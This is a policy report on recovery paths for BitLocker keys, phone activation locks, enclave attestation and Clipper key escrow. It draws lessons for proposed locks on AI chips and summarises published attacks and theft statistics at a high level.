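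The fix, released for Windows 11 in May, prevents machines with that setting from installing the new boot manager. These machines start normally but lack the latest start-up protection until an administrator removes the setting or suspends BitLocker for the installation. Windows Server 2025 got the fix in June, two months after the faulty update, according to Clubic's *Deux mois plus tard, Microsoft corrige enfin le bug Windows* (2026). Windows Report's *Windows 10 KB5094127 May Trigger BitLocker Recovery Key Prompt* (2026) reports that Microsoft was still warning Windows 10 users about the problem that month.

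Notebookcheck (2026) counted the April fault as the fourth of its kind since August 2022, but it left out the one in October 2025, so there were at least five. Microsoft did not advise administrators to skip the April update, which fixed 167 security holes, including one that attackers were already using. After frequent lockouts, however, administrators may delay updates anyway. A rule that stopped AI chips with outdated firmware would take that option away, since owners could be locked out either by installing a faulty release or by missing the update deadline.

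### Who holds the recovery keys

Users who could find their key lost no data to these faults. Users who never knew about BitLocker are unlikely to have written a key down, so Microsoft recommends storing a copy in the user's Microsoft account, where the user can read it from another device. This is the default for personal computers. Microsoft says it often receives requests for keys that users never backed up, so exceptions must be fairly common, although Windows Latest states that a copy is always stored in the account.

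Companies store their keys in Active Directory or in Entra ID, Microsoft's online equivalent. Microsoft's *Manage BitLocker recovery keys and user self-service options* recommends that a device not start encrypting until the directory has a copy of its key. Companies may let employees look up the keys for their own machines. Otherwise, a technician confirms who is asking, matches the number on the recovery screen to the stored key, and notes the reason. The system logs every time someone reads a key.

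A recovery key that someone has read aloud or copied down still opens the drive, so Microsoft advises replacing it after use. Devices can replace keys automatically, but the setting is off by default. If a company leaves it off and doesn't replace keys by hand, a growing number of former employees, technicians and repairers will be able to unlock its laptops if they get hold of them.

The directory also lets the employer unlock a laptop without the employee. Microsoft suggests forcing a laptop into recovery before giving it to another employee, so that the new user cannot get in without the organisation's key. This is reasonable when the company owns the laptop and its data, but a company that stores the key to someone's personal computer has no such claim to the files.

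### The FBI's warrant

In early 2025 the FBI served Microsoft with a search warrant for the recovery keys to three laptops. Investigators in Guam believed the laptops held evidence of a plot to steal money from the island's Covid unemployment programme. Microsoft handed over the keys. Forbes' *Microsoft Gave FBI Keys To Unlock Encrypted Data Exposing Major Privacy Flaw* (2026) made the case widely known the following January.

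Microsoft confirmed a report that it gave BitLocker keys to the FBI. It says it receives about 20 requests for keys a year and complies if the order is valid and it has the key, according to HotHardware's *Microsoft Gave BitLocker Encryption Keys To The FBI, Report Claims*. In many cases it doesn't have the key because the user never stored one with Microsoft.

TechRepublic's *Microsoft Shared BitLocker Keys With FBI, Raising Privacy Fears* (2026) reports that the news alarmed privacy experts and reopened the argument over who controls encrypted data. The warrant was lawful and the investigators were pursuing a specific crime, so this was not an abuse of the recovery system. But the keys worked for the FBI just as they would have for the laptops' owners. A recovery key contains no record of who is using it or why. A dishonest employee with access to the stored keys, or a government with weaker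 courts, could use them in the same way.

In a comment on *Microsoft is Giving the FBI BitLocker Keys* (2026), a post by the security expert Bruce Schneier, Vesselin Bontchev argued that the problem was less that Microsoft stores the keys than that it can read them. He suggested encrypting them, for example with a key in the device's TPM. A TPM key would keep Microsoft from reading them, but it would fail in several of the cases that recovery keys exist for. If the motherboard fails, the TPM key is lost with it, and the stored copy can't be decrypted. Encrypting the copy with a password known only to the user would avoid that, but users forget passwords. Another reader defended Microsoft on that ground, saying that most people will lose a password at least once and need an easy way back in.

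That defence explains why Microsoft stores the keys, but it doesn't justify how little many users know about it. Someone who has never heard of BitLocker cannot have made an informed choice to leave a copy of the key with a company that courts can compel to hand it over. For that person the recovery path comes close to a backdoor, even though Microsoft documents it openly. Microsoft's support staff will not supply a lost key, so an owner who has also lost access to their Microsoft account may be less able to get the key than an investigator with a warrant.

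People who know about the stored copy can avoid the risk by printing the key or saving it to a file instead of leaving it with Microsoft, but if they lose the key, they lose their files. The owner of a restricted AI chip would not have this choice. Any government with power over whoever held the key could demand it to unlock chips or, if the same key could revoke a licence, to stop them from working.

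## Activation locks on phones

BitLocker keeps a thief from reading the files on a stolen laptop, but the thief can erase them and keep a working computer. Phone makers set out to prevent thieves from ending up with a working phone. A thief may be able to wipe a stolen iPhone or Android phone, but a protected phone won't work again until someone enters the previous user's account login or screen lock. The same requirement applies to people who forgot a password, inherited a phone or bought one second-hand.

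### How the lock survives erasure

Apple introduced its version, Activation Lock, in September 2013. It became a default feature with the iPhone 6 a year later, according to Consumer Reports (2015). The lock turns on when the owner sets up Find My, Apple's service for locating lost devices, and Apple then records on its own servers which account the phone belongs to. Apple's *Activation Lock security* describes what happens when someone sets up the phone after erasing it:

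1. Once the phone has a Wi-Fi connection, it asks an Apple server for an activation certificate.
2. If the phone is locked, it asks for the account details of the person who turned the lock on.
3. Setup goes no further until the phone obtains a valid certificate.

Erasing a stolen phone doesn't remove the activation lock because the record of the lock is stored off the phone. The account password releases the lock and, according to an archived Apple support page, so does the phone's own passcode.

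Google's equivalent, factory reset protection, keeps its record on the phone. Android Authority explains that Android creates a key when the user first adds a Google account and stores it in a protected area that a reset does not erase. Only a reset from the Settings menu removes the key, because the user must first unlock the screen. A reset with the phone's buttons leaves the key in place because anyone holding the phone could do it, and a remote reset leaves it because the phone has usually been lost or stolen. After either of these resets, the next user needs the old screen lock or a Google account that was already on the phone. Google's *Help prevent others from using your device without permission* warns that someone with neither will not be able to use the phone.

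Because the record was kept on the phone, thieves could try to tamper with it. Many bypasses turned the protection off by skipping the setup screens. According to Android Authority, this no longer works in Android 15, released in 2024, and the phone blocks new accounts, screen locks and apps until the owner signs in. In May 2025 Google announced that it would disable every function of a phone reset without the owner's authorisation.

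Apple's servers check a phone only when someone activates or restores it. If the servers went down, people could not set up phones, but phones already in use would keep working. An AI chip with an expiring licence would need repeated renewals, so a long enough outage would stop chips that were working normally.

### California's reversibility rule

In 2014 a California law, SB 962, made activation locks compulsory on phones. The San Francisco District Attorney's Office, which sponsored the bill, reported that smartphone theft accounted for 60% of the city's robberies. Several manufacturers already offered locks, but the bill's supporters wanted them on by default. According to the California Assembly Committee on Business, Professions and Consumer Protection's *Bill Analysis* (2014), they reasoned that thieves would give up only if they expected most stolen phones to be useless. The committee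 compared this to herd immunity, which can require vaccinating 80% to 95% of a population.

The California Business and Professions Code's *Section 22761* (2017) requires a lock on smartphones made since July 2015 and sold new in California. The lock must withstand a factory reset or a return to an older operating system, and must keep an unauthorised user from reactivating the phone on a mobile network. It must also "be reversible", so that the phone's essential features "can be restored by an authorized user" who gets the phone back.

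The law requires a recovery path but does not define an authorised user. The term clearly covers someone who remembers the password to a stolen phone that police have returned, but it is much less clear whether it covers a widow, a second-hand buyer or an owner who has forgotten the account. The law does not oblige manufacturers to help these people, and it exempts second-hand sales. Manufacturers therefore decide who can use the recovery path and what proof to require.

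A locked phone must still be able to call 911 and receive emergency alerts. These form a baseline ruleset, a minimum set of uses that the device always permits. Retailers who knowingly sell phones without a compliant lock risk a penalty of $500 to $2,500 per phone.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supported anti-theft technology but opposed making it compulsory. In its letter to the committee, EFF (2014) called the required lock a backdoor because police or criminals might find a way to trigger it. The bill already let users opt out and applied existing legal limits to government requests, but EFF thought these protections were not enough, since few people change default settings.

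Apple's design supports part of this concern, because the server that can refuse a certificate to a thief could also refuse one to anyone else, by mistake or under orders. The refusal would take effect only at the phone's next activation, so it would be a poor way to silence a crowd, but it could stop someone from using a phone they had just bought.

### Did the locks reduce theft?

Most early figures came from officials who were campaigning for compulsory locks. Fortune (2014) reported the first comparisons between iPhones and Samsung phones, which had no comparable lock until April 2014. SFBay, a local news site, later published San Francisco's full-year counts. 9to5Mac's *Theft-deterrence of Activation Lock lower than expected in some cities* summarised less encouraging figures from the Wall Street Journal for other cities.

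| City | Period | Change in iPhone theft or robbery | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | First five months of 2014 | −19% | Samsung +40%, all robberies −10% |
| San Francisco | Six months from September 2013 | −38% | Samsung +12% |
| San Francisco | 2014 against 2013 | −40% | Other smartphones −2% |
| Oakland | Six months from September 2013 | −11% | None given |
| Austin | Six months from September 2013 | −17% | None given |
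| Seattle | Six months from September 2013 | +32% | None given |

San Francisco's full-year counts are the best evidence that the lock deterred robbery. Robberies of iPhones fell from 1,559 to 936, while robberies of all smartphones fell from 2,368 to 1,728. By subtraction, robberies of other smartphones went from 809 to 792. A general drop in crime should have reduced robberies of both kinds of phone, and thieves switching brands should have increased robberies of the other phones.

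Policing complicates this comparison. The Assembly committee noted that smartphone thefts on San Francisco's transit system had fallen by 77% after the city hired more officers to patrol it. Extra patrols might have reduced thefts of every brand while some thieves switched from iPhones to other phones, and the two effects could have cancelled out for those other phones. The early Samsung figures suggest that some thieves did switch. WBUR's *iPhone Kill Switch Reducing Theft* (2014) reported that New York's attorney general, Eric Schneiderman, thought so too.

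Thieves switching to other brands also makes a British government analysis harder to interpret. Civil Service Quarterly (2014) reported that Apple phones in London went from about twice Samsung's theft rate to about one and a half times in the 100 days after Apple released its new software. Suppose thieves had stolen 200 Apple phones and 100 Samsung phones. If they then stole 20 fewer Apple phones and 20 more Samsung phones, the ratio would fall from 2 to 1.5, but the total number of thefts would still be 300.

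The size of the reported fall in thefts also depends on the measure. Fortune's *Those 'kill switches' on smartphones are working* (2015) reported that smartphone theft in London had dropped by half. MacSurfer's *Kill switches 'cut thefts' in London, New York and San Francisco* explains that this was the change in the monthly average since Apple introduced its lock, and that comparing two twelve-month periods gave a fall of 40%.

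These figures suggest that Activation Lock probably reduced iPhone theft in some cities. They don't show how much it reduced phone theft overall, and Seattle's figures suggest that the effect may not be the same everywhere. San Francisco's district attorney, George Gascón, said the weaker results occurred because older iPhones did not have the lock on by default and thieves could still sell locked phones for parts.

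The evidence that the law itself reduced theft is weaker. In 2017 Gascón credited SB 962 with a 50% fall in San Francisco's smartphone thefts since 2013, according to MacSurfer's *Cellphone kill switches kill cellphone snatchers*. But the 27% fall in robberies during 2014 came before the law applied to any phone, and in early 2015 Gascón attributed the decline to locks that manufacturers were already installing. The law may have spread the locks to more brands, but its effect is hard to separate from a change already under way.

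Phone thefts and robberies in London reached 81,439 in 2024, a decade after activation locks became standard on iPhones. They fell to 71,867 in 2025 and by a further 19% in the first eight months of 2026, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Met seizes hundreds of stolen phones as thefts hit four-year low* (2026). Apple strengthened its protections worldwide in 2026, but this came after the 12% fall in 2025, and the police had already stepped up action against thieves and the gangs behind them in response to the 2024 figures.

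The News International's *Apple teams up with London police to crack down on iPhone theft* (2026) reported that iPhone theft fell by 18% in a year. Theft of all phones fell by about the same amount, although the periods differ and iPhones may make up much of the total. If Apple's change had been the main cause, iPhone theft should have fallen faster than theft of other phones. Reactivations of stolen iPhones are a more direct measure of the lock's effect, and IBTimes UK's *Apple Kill Switch Makes Stolen iPhones Unsellable Worldwide* (2026) reported that these had fallen by 60%. The lock may therefore be working well at preventing reuse without yet doing much to deter theft.

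### Honest people with locked phones

The economists Galiani and Jaitman modelled goods that stop working when stolen, and concluded that such goods would probably make society better off. Their result depends on the goods failing only after a theft. A phone, however, can detect only that the person setting it up lacks the right account or passcode, which is also true of many honest people.

Such cases arise most easily when a phone is sold. The seller erases the phone but forgets to remove it from their account, and the buyer cannot activate it. Apple used to run a web page where buyers could enter a phone's serial number to check whether it was locked. It took the page down in January 2017, according to MacRumors' *Apple Removes Tool to Check if an iPhone or iPad is Activation* (2017). 9to5Mac noted that a video had shown people using the tool maliciously, which may be why Apple removed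 it. The removal made that abuse harder but left honest buyers more dependent on the seller's word.

Refurbishers receive locked phones in bulk. Peter Schindler, who founded the Colorado refurbisher The Wireless Alliance, told iFixit in 2019 that his company received four to six thousand locked iPhones a month and had to scrap them or break them up for parts. Some were probably stolen, but a thief has little reason to give a phone to a recycler, and many owners presumably forgot to turn off the lock.

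A refurbisher rarely has the original receipt or any way to reach the donor. Apple knows which account each phone belongs to, so it could forward a refurbisher's request and release the phone if the account holder agreed. This would help when donors had simply forgotten to turn off the lock, but not when they had died or no longer read messages sent to the account. Criminals could also send account holders fake versions of these requests.

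### Proof of purchase, release by the seller and management codes

An owner who cannot sign in can show Apple proof of purchase and ask it to remove the lock. Since February 2021, customers in the United States have been able to start a request online with an email address and the phone's serial number, according to MacRumors' *Apple Launches Self-Serve Portal for Initiating Activation Lock Removal Requests* (2021). Apple excludes phones managed by a business or school and phones in Lost Mode, which an owner turns on after losing a device.

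The Lost Mode rule makes sense because a receipt shows who bought a phone but not whether someone stole it later. But the rule can also hurt an honest buyer if a dishonest seller keeps the phone on their account, sells it, and then marks it as lost. Apple would then not accept the buyer's genuine receipt.

Apple, like Dell, asks the owner for documents, but it then changes a record on its own servers instead of issuing a code. Outsiders therefore have no code to forge and must deceive Apple or someone who can sign in.

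The simplest way to clear the activation lock on a second-hand iPhone is for the previous owner to remove the phone from their account, which they can do online without having it. This costs nothing and requires no judgement from Apple, but the buyer must be able to find the seller, and the seller must be willing to help. Since 2021, Apple has also let users name a legacy contact, who can have the lock removed after the user dies by giving Apple an access key and a death certificate.

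When an employee leaves without signing out of a managed iPhone, the organisation can release it with a bypass code collected in advance. Apple makes this code available for only 15 days after the organisation first puts the phone under supervision, and if the organisation's management system has not collected it by then, nobody can retrieve it. The short window gives anyone else less time to collect the code, but an administrator who sets up the system badly may not discover the mistake until an employee leaves.

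On Android, an organisation can choose a Google account that will reactivate its phones after a reset, as ManageEngine's *Enterprise Factory Reset Protection* describes. A single account is easier to manage than a separate code for every phone, but it is also more valuable to an attacker, who could use it to reactivate every stolen phone that accepts it.

An organisation can override the activation lock on a phone it issues to an employee because it owns the phone and the employee only uses it. Data centre operators might reasonably want the same power over chips they rent to customers. That power would not settle a dispute between an operator and a regulator, because the lock would then be restraining the operator.

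### Locking the parts as well

Thieves could still sell the parts of a phone locked by Activation Lock, because its screen, camera and battery worked in other phones. Apple announced in April 2024 that it would extend the lock to parts, and did so that year in iOS 18. If an iPhone under repair detects a supported part from a phone with Activation Lock or Lost Mode enabled, it restricts calibration, the step that makes a replacement part work properly in its new phone.

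Refurbishers also used the parts trade to recover some value from donated phones they could not unlock. Apple's change reduces both what a thief can earn from a stolen phone and what a recycler can save from an abandoned one, because the parts carry the same record in either case. Operators of AI clusters would face a similar problem if a lock covered memory, circuit boards or network equipment as well as the chips. One unreleased part could then delay the repair of an expensive machine.

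### Attacks on the lock and on its recovery path

In September 2019 a researcher known as axi0mX published checkm8, an exploit for a flaw in the first code an iPhone runs when it starts. That code is in read-only memory inside the processor, so Apple could not fix it in phones it had already sold. The flaw affected models from the iPhone 4S to the iPhone X. An attacker needed physical access to the phone, and the effect did not last through a restart.

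Checkm8 made it possible to attack the lock itself. Tools built on it could get some phones past the setup screen, though mobile service often didn't work afterward. Apple's servers still listed these phones as locked, so restoring the normal software would bring the lock back. The one flaw exposed many models, but each bypassed phone was impaired and worth less than a properly unlocked one.

SB 962 includes a rule for flaws that no software update can fix. If someone defeats the lock through such a flaw, the seller may be liable only if the manufacturer or operating system provider had told the seller before the sale that the flaw could not be fixed. This protects sellers from liability for flaws they could not know about. The rule does nothing for phones already sold, and it gives manufacturers a reason to delay admitting that a flaw is permanent.

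Thieves who attack the recovery path get a better result. In 2019 the technology site Motherboard reported that criminals had deceived Apple Store employees, who could override the lock. If Apple accepts a false story or a forged receipt, it removes the record from its servers and the stolen phone works normally. But the attacker has to repeat the deception for each phone, and Apple can look for patterns in the requests.

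Criminals can also deceive the owner. The Metropolitan Police reported in October 2026 that as phone security improved, thieves were increasingly posing as trusted organisations and contacting victims on their other devices to obtain passwords, and that some used threats. This too is an attack on the recovery path, since the real owner uses the password to regain access, and improving the start-up code would not stop it.

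A thief who has watched the owner type a passcode may be able to use it to release the lock without deceiving anyone. In 2024, Apple responded with Stolen Device Protection. When the iPhone is away from familiar places, this feature requires a face or fingerprint scan and an hour's wait before anyone can change the account password. The wait also delays honest owners, but it gives theft victims time to mark the phone as lost.

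The delay helps against phone theft because the victim can raise the alarm. If a smuggler asks to unlock AI chips he bought himself, there is no victim to object, so the authoriser would have to use the delay to check where the chips are and who is running them.

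## Secure enclaves and recovery after a key is compromised

When someone copies the signing key out of a secure enclave, the people who need to recover are those who rely on the machine's attestation, such as cloud customers who send it confidential data or a regulator who accepts its record of what an AI chip has been doing. Unlike the owner of a stolen phone, the machine's owner may have lost nothing, because the machine usually keeps working and the owner may be the person who copied the key.

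Confidential computing is the industry's name for running cloud customers' software in enclaves. Intel makes two kinds of enclave. Software Guard Extensions (SGX) protects part of a single program, while Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) protects a whole virtual machine, the kind of simulated computer that cloud customers rent. AMD's equivalent of TDX is SEV-SNP.

### How a processor gets a key that others trust

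Intel builds a secret into each processor. *SGX TCB Recovery* (Anati, 2016) describes the original scheme, in which Intel's own enclaves used the secret to prove to an Intel server that they were running on a genuine processor, and then registered a public key with the server. Another enclave signed attestations with the matching private key.

In the current scheme, an Intel enclave on the machine creates the signing key. A second enclave signs that key with another key, which the processor derives from its built-in secret and the version of its security software. Intel issues a certificate for this derived key. All such certificates lead back to a single Intel root key. Fortanix, a confidential computing company, points out that anyone checking an attestation from an Intel machine ultimately relies on that root key.

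The remote party, or verifier, then checks four things:

1. The signature is valid, its certificates lead back to Intel's root, and nobody has revoked them.
2. The fingerprint of the software in the enclave matches the expected one.
3. The machine's security version is recent enough. Intel publishes a signed list of its updates and of the versions it considers insecure.
4. The statement answers a fresh challenge, so it cannot be a recording of an old one.

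Intel's ratings for a machine include "UpToDate", "OutOfDate" and "ConfigurationNeeded". A fully patched machine can be rated "ConfigurationNeeded" because of a setting such as hyper-threading, which lets each processor core work on two tasks at once. The verifier decides which ratings to accept.

Even a perfect attestation result may not show which machine the verifier is talking to. Researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden found that an attacker could divert a connection so that a customer checked a genuine server but sent data to a compromised one. They tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented the attack, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026). The affected systems included one that Meta uses for WhatsApp.

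### What one stolen key can do

A signature proves that the signer had the private key, but not that the key was still inside an enclave. An ordinary program with a stolen key can sign a statement listing the expected software and the latest security version, and the statement will pass all four checks. A customer might then send confidential data to an unprotected machine, or a regulator might accept a false record of a training run.

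The thief can use one key to make any number of fake devices appear genuine. Under Intel's current scheme, they would all present the same processor's certificate, so a verifier that kept good records might notice one processor reporting from two places. There would be no duplicate reports to notice if an owner used the key only to make false statements about the machine the key came from.

Intel's older scheme made stolen keys much harder to trace because its group signatures protected users' privacy by hiding which processor in a large group had signed. In August 2018 academic researchers disclosed Foreshadow, a software-only attack that could extract attestation keys from SGX processors. A verifier could not distinguish a statement signed with a stolen key from one signed by an honest machine, so one compromised processor cast doubt on the whole group. Intel responded with a patch and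 new keys.

### Intel's recovery process in order

Intel calls this process TCB recovery. The trusted computing base (TCB) is everything that has to work correctly for an enclave to be secure, including the processor's circuits, its firmware and Intel's own enclaves. Intel's *Platform Security Guidance* gives the dates for a round that began in August 2025:

1. On 12 August 2025 Intel disclosed a set of flaws and released updates to fix them.
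2. Operators got new firmware from the makers of their servers and installed it. The update raised the machine's security version.
3. Since the processor derives its key partly from that version, an updated machine had a new key. Intel made new certificates available from the day of disclosure.
4. Intel also published new verification data that day, which rated unpatched machines as out of date. Verifiers could ask for the new data immediately, but it became the default only on 12 August 2026.

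Replacing the key matters because an attacker may already have the old one. The new key has to be one that nobody can calculate from its predecessor. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, explain how AMD does this with a chain of hashes. Each processor has a secret root seed, which belongs to version 255, the highest possible. Every lower version's seed is the hash of the one above it:

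seed for version (*v* − 1) = hash(seed for version *v*)

In simplified form, firmware at version 10 receives the root seed hashed 245 times, and version 11 receives it hashed 244 times. Newer firmware can compute the older seeds by hashing again. But a hash can't be reversed, so a thief who has version 10's seed cannot use it to compute version 11's. AMD's bulletins, such as *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration*, list the minimum version that a verifier should require after each patch.

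### Honest operators who patch late

TCB recovery is easier on operators than most recovery paths for laptops and phones. A machine still works if its operator misses an update. Customers' software may refuse to send it data, but installing the update restores its rating, and nobody has to judge whether the operator acted in bad faith or was just slow.

Intel warns that if it changed the ratings at once, verifiers could deny service to a large share of their users. Its older guidance let verifiers allow a grace period by keeping their previous verification data until it expired, typically for 30 days. The default is now 12 months. Some operators need the time because the fix requires a restart or because they have to wait for their server's manufacturer to release new firmware.

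The grace period also helps attackers. On 10 February 2026, Intel (2026) disclosed flaws in TDX that it rated high severity. Verifiers that use the default data will not lower a machine's status for lacking the fix until 10 February 2027. An owner who wanted to exploit these flaws could leave them unpatched for a year and look no different from an operator who is slow to install updates.

PowerDVD, a program for playing Blu-ray discs, shows how recovery can fail when the owner is the person under suspicion. It used SGX to keep the keys for ultra-high-definition discs from the PC's owner. *SGX.Fail: How Stuff Gets eXposed* explains that PowerDVD also accepted out-of-date machines because requiring customers to install firmware updates was impractical. The researchers extracted attestation keys from one of these machines and used them to obtain the disc keys. A patch existed, but it could not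 protect the discs as long as PowerDVD accepted machines without it.

Some honest owners cannot catch up. When Intel ends general updates for a processor, it may offer extended servicing for a fee. Later it stops assessing the processor for flaws, and from the next recovery round the machine can no longer get a positive result. This is sensible because Intel cannot vouch for a processor it no longer assesses. But if an AI chip needed a positive result to run, the manufacturer would determine when the chip stopped working by choosing when to end support.

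A legitimate repair can also make a device fail attestation. Nvidia repairs some of its Hopper GPUs, a generation of AI chips, by burning fuses that permanently turn off faulty memory channels. Older drivers did not recognise the repaired chips, so the chips failed attestation until the operator installed a newer driver. Nvidia told customers to cite its advisory when explaining to their security teams that this was a known hardware change and not a breach. A security team can accept that explanation and keep the machine running, but an automatic lock would need the repair to be on its list of accepted hardware changes already.

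### Flaws in permanent code

TCB recovery can replace firmware and keys, but it depends on parts of the processor that nobody can change after manufacture. Intel lists the processor's logic among these, and AMD's first start-up code is also fixed. A fault there may expose the root seed. Raising the version number would not stop an attacker who has the root seed, because every version's seed comes from it and the attacker can calculate the keys for all versions, including those AMD has not yet released.

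Shen and Qin extracted the root seed from EPYC Milan, AMD's first generation of processors with the hash chain, using software alone and relying partly on a flaw in the permanent start-up code. An attacker with the seed could forge attestations for any firmware version. AMD's earlier processors were weaker still because they signed with a single key that never changed, so firmware updates could not help once someone had stolen it.

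Verifiers must either reject every processor of the affected model, which shuts out all its honest owners, or reject only the processors whose secrets they know to be compromised. Nvidia supports the second option with an online service, described in its *API Documentation*, that reports whether a device's identity certificate is still valid.

Revoking a single device's certificate works only if someone knows that its key has leaked. In the Intel forum post *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform*, Elod worried that a previous owner of a second-hand processor could have taken its key months or years before the sale and kept it for later. Elod asked Intel what recovery it supported, how long it took, and whether inspecting a machine and then physically sealing it would be enough. The post still had no replies in November 2025.

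An inspection can show that nobody is tampering with a machine now, but it cannot rule out that someone copied its key earlier. The buyer of a second-hand AI chip could therefore lose access because of something a previous owner did, and would have no way to prove that the key was never copied. Revocation might also be permanent. An Nvidia GPU's identity key is fused into the chip, so restoring trust would presumably mean replacing the chip.

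### Physical attacks on current servers

TCB recovery also assumes that an updated machine can keep its new key secret. Since October 2025, researchers have shown that current servers cannot do this against an attacker with physical access.

That month, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and elsewhere published TEE.fail. Using equipment that cost less than $1,000, they extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD enclaves, including attestation keys from fully updated machines with trusted status (The Hacker News, 2025). An update would give such a machine a new key, but the same attack could presumably extract that one too.

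Another attack, Battering RAM, works on an older generation of servers. According to the Belgian university KU Leuven, its researchers used the attack to extract sensitive data with hardware that cost less than €50. *TEE Anchor* (2026) notes that fixing the weakness behind both attacks requires changing the processor's hardware. New processors could include that change, but firmware updates cannot add it to servers already in use.

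The latest attack, DDRop, became public in September 2026. De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues report in *DDRop* (2026) that it can interfere with protected virtual machines on Intel and AMD servers, and that on Intel's TDX it can forge the evidence that a virtual machine is trustworthy. The attacker must already control the server's software and have brief access to the hardware, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026).

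### What this means for Nvidia's confidential computing

Nvidia's confidential computing extends an enclave on the server's main processor to the AI chips beside it. According to *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), each GPU has its own identity key and runs only firmware that Nvidia has signed. The customer's software runs in a virtual machine protected by Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV. The software checks the GPU's attestation before using the GPU, and the two then exchange encrypted data. To verify the attestation, a service described in Nvidia's *Architecture Overview* compares the GPU's measurements with signed reference values.

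The GPU's protection depends on the main processor, which another company makes. Intel states that the main processor's enclave has to establish trust in the GPU and manage the data passing between them. TEE.fail showed that an attacker with attestation keys taken from the main processor could compromise Nvidia's confidential computing and run AI workloads without any enclave protection. A remote customer could receive valid-looking attestation evidence while the operator read the customer's data.

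If the main processor's key is compromised, the damage for a regulator depends on what the attestation is supposed to prove. A GPU's own signature that it is a genuine Nvidia chip running signed firmware does not depend on that key. Evidence about which model or dataset someone used depends on the key if it comes from software in the main processor's enclave. *PAL\*M* (2026), a scheme for proving properties of large AI models, relies on Intel's TDX and Nvidia's H100 chips in this way. It leaves physical attacks, including swapping the GPUs, out of its scope. A lock built entirely into the AI chip would not depend on the main processor's key, but it would need its own physical protection.

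### Why vendors exclude physical access

A threat model sets out which attacks a product is meant to resist. In its bulletin *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel said the research did not change its earlier position that such physical attacks were outside its threat model. AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no mitigations because such attacks were also outside its own threat model. It had given earlier researchers a similar answer in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*.

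AMD sometimes fixes flaws that it considers outside its threat model. In August 2026, AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) listed updates for one such flaw, which required physical access. But customers cannot count on a fix for an excluded flaw, and AMD may have none to release if the weakness is in the hardware itself.

Nvidia's position is less clear. Nertney and Mandakolathur count "basic physical attacks" as in scope and "sophisticated physical attacks" as out of scope. One of their stated goals is to stop devices attached to memory connections from leaking data. But they also say that the main processor's manufacturer protects data in the server's main memory, and Intel and AMD exclude attacks of this kind. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) observes that Nvidia's threat model inherits those manufacturers' assumptions. Nvidia therefore seems to be aiming for more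 protection than the parts it relies on can provide.

The exclusion is reasonable for many cloud customers, who mostly worry about hackers and other customers on the same server. Neither group can usually enter the data centre. *TEE Anchor* notes that machines in tightly guarded data centres are harder to attack physically, and proposes that organisations vouch for the machines they run. A verifier would then rely on the organisation's guards and procedures as well as the processor.

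This reasoning fails when the chip's owner is the suspect. The guards work for the owner, who decides who may open the servers and for how long. An outsider would struggle to get the control over both software and hardware that DDRop needs, but a server's owner already has it. A regulator who suspects the owner also has little reason to trust the owner's assurance that the machine is well guarded.

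An authoriser would have to get its assurance from someone else, such as independent inspectors, or from the hardware itself. Tamper-responsive enclosures are one possibility. AMD is already adding protection against physical attacks to some of its chips, according to *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* (Amir, 2026).

The authoriser would also need an agreement with the manufacturer about what happens after a physical attack. Under the terms in Intel's and AMD's bulletins, a regulator who discovered that an owner had extracted a key could not count on a patch. The regulator could stop trusting that machine, but other owners of the same model might also have extracted keys without being caught. If it stopped trusting the whole model, every honest owner would need new hardware.

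## Recovery keys in escrow: the Clipper chip and Apple's keychain vaults

An enclave in a customer's server has to protect its keys in a building that someone else controls. In key escrow, a third party stores a recovery key and can choose its own building, guards and hardware, but must also decide who may use the key. Under the Clipper system, which the US government announced in April 1993, two agencies would release keys to investigators with legal authority for a wiretap. Apple's escrow for iCloud Keychain, which stores people's saved passwords, opens only for someone who knows the user's code, and Apple destroyed the cards that would have let it make exceptions.

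### How the Clipper chip worked

In 1992 AT&T announced a device that encrypted telephone calls. The government feared that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps and persuaded AT&T to switch to a chip with a built-in way for investigators to listen, according to *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (Blaze, 2011). Matt Blaze was a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories when AT&T made the switch.

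The chip, called Clipper, used a cipher named Skipjack that the National Security Agency (NSA) had designed. Skipjack's keys were 80 bits long, so trying every key would have taken about 17 million times as many attempts as with the standard cipher of the time, which had 56-bit keys. The NSA kept Skipjack secret, and the *Escrowed Encryption Standard* (1994), from the US standards agency NIST, allowed it only in hardware that resists reverse engineering. *Key Escrowing Today* (Denning and Smid, 1994) explains that publishing the cipher would have let anyone build products that used it without the escrow. Smid managed the escrow programme at NIST, and Denning had reviewed Skipjack for the government.

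Each chip had its own unit key. NIST held one component of it and the Treasury Department held the other:

unit key = component 1 XOR component 2

XOR compares two numbers bit by bit and gives 1 where they differ and 0 where they match. Because the components were random, neither component alone revealed anything about the unit key. If the designers had cut the key in half, a thief with one half would have had only 40 bits left to guess.

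Two phones agreed on a new session key for every call. Each chip then sent an access field containing the session key (encrypted with the unit key), the chip's serial number and a checksum. A "family key" that all the chips shared encrypted the whole field. To listen to a call, investigators would:

1. Intercept the call and decrypt the access field with the family key, which revealed the serial number.
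2. Send the serial number to both agencies and certify that they had legal authority for the wiretap.
3. Combine the two components in a special machine to rebuild the unit key.
4. Use the unit key to decrypt the session key, and the session key to decrypt the call.

A unit key could decrypt every call its phone made, so investigators had to erase it when their authority expired. In the early version, two officers from each agency would take disks from a double-locked safe and carry them to the wiretap site. Each agency kept four copies of its components in two places, since losing either component would have made the unit key unrecoverable. The planned final version would send the components electronically, so investigators could start listening within two hours. That would have been much more convenient, but it would also have given remote attackers a network to attack.

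The phone's owner gained nothing from the escrow. If a session key is lost during a call, the phones can simply agree on another.

### Blaze's finding

In 1994 Blaze tested a prototype card that brought the same escrow feature to email and other computer data. He found that a user could send an access field that the receiving device accepted but investigators could not use, while Skipjack still protected the message. The receiving chip did not have the sender's unit key, so it could not check the most important part of the field and relied on a checksum that was too short to stop a determined user.

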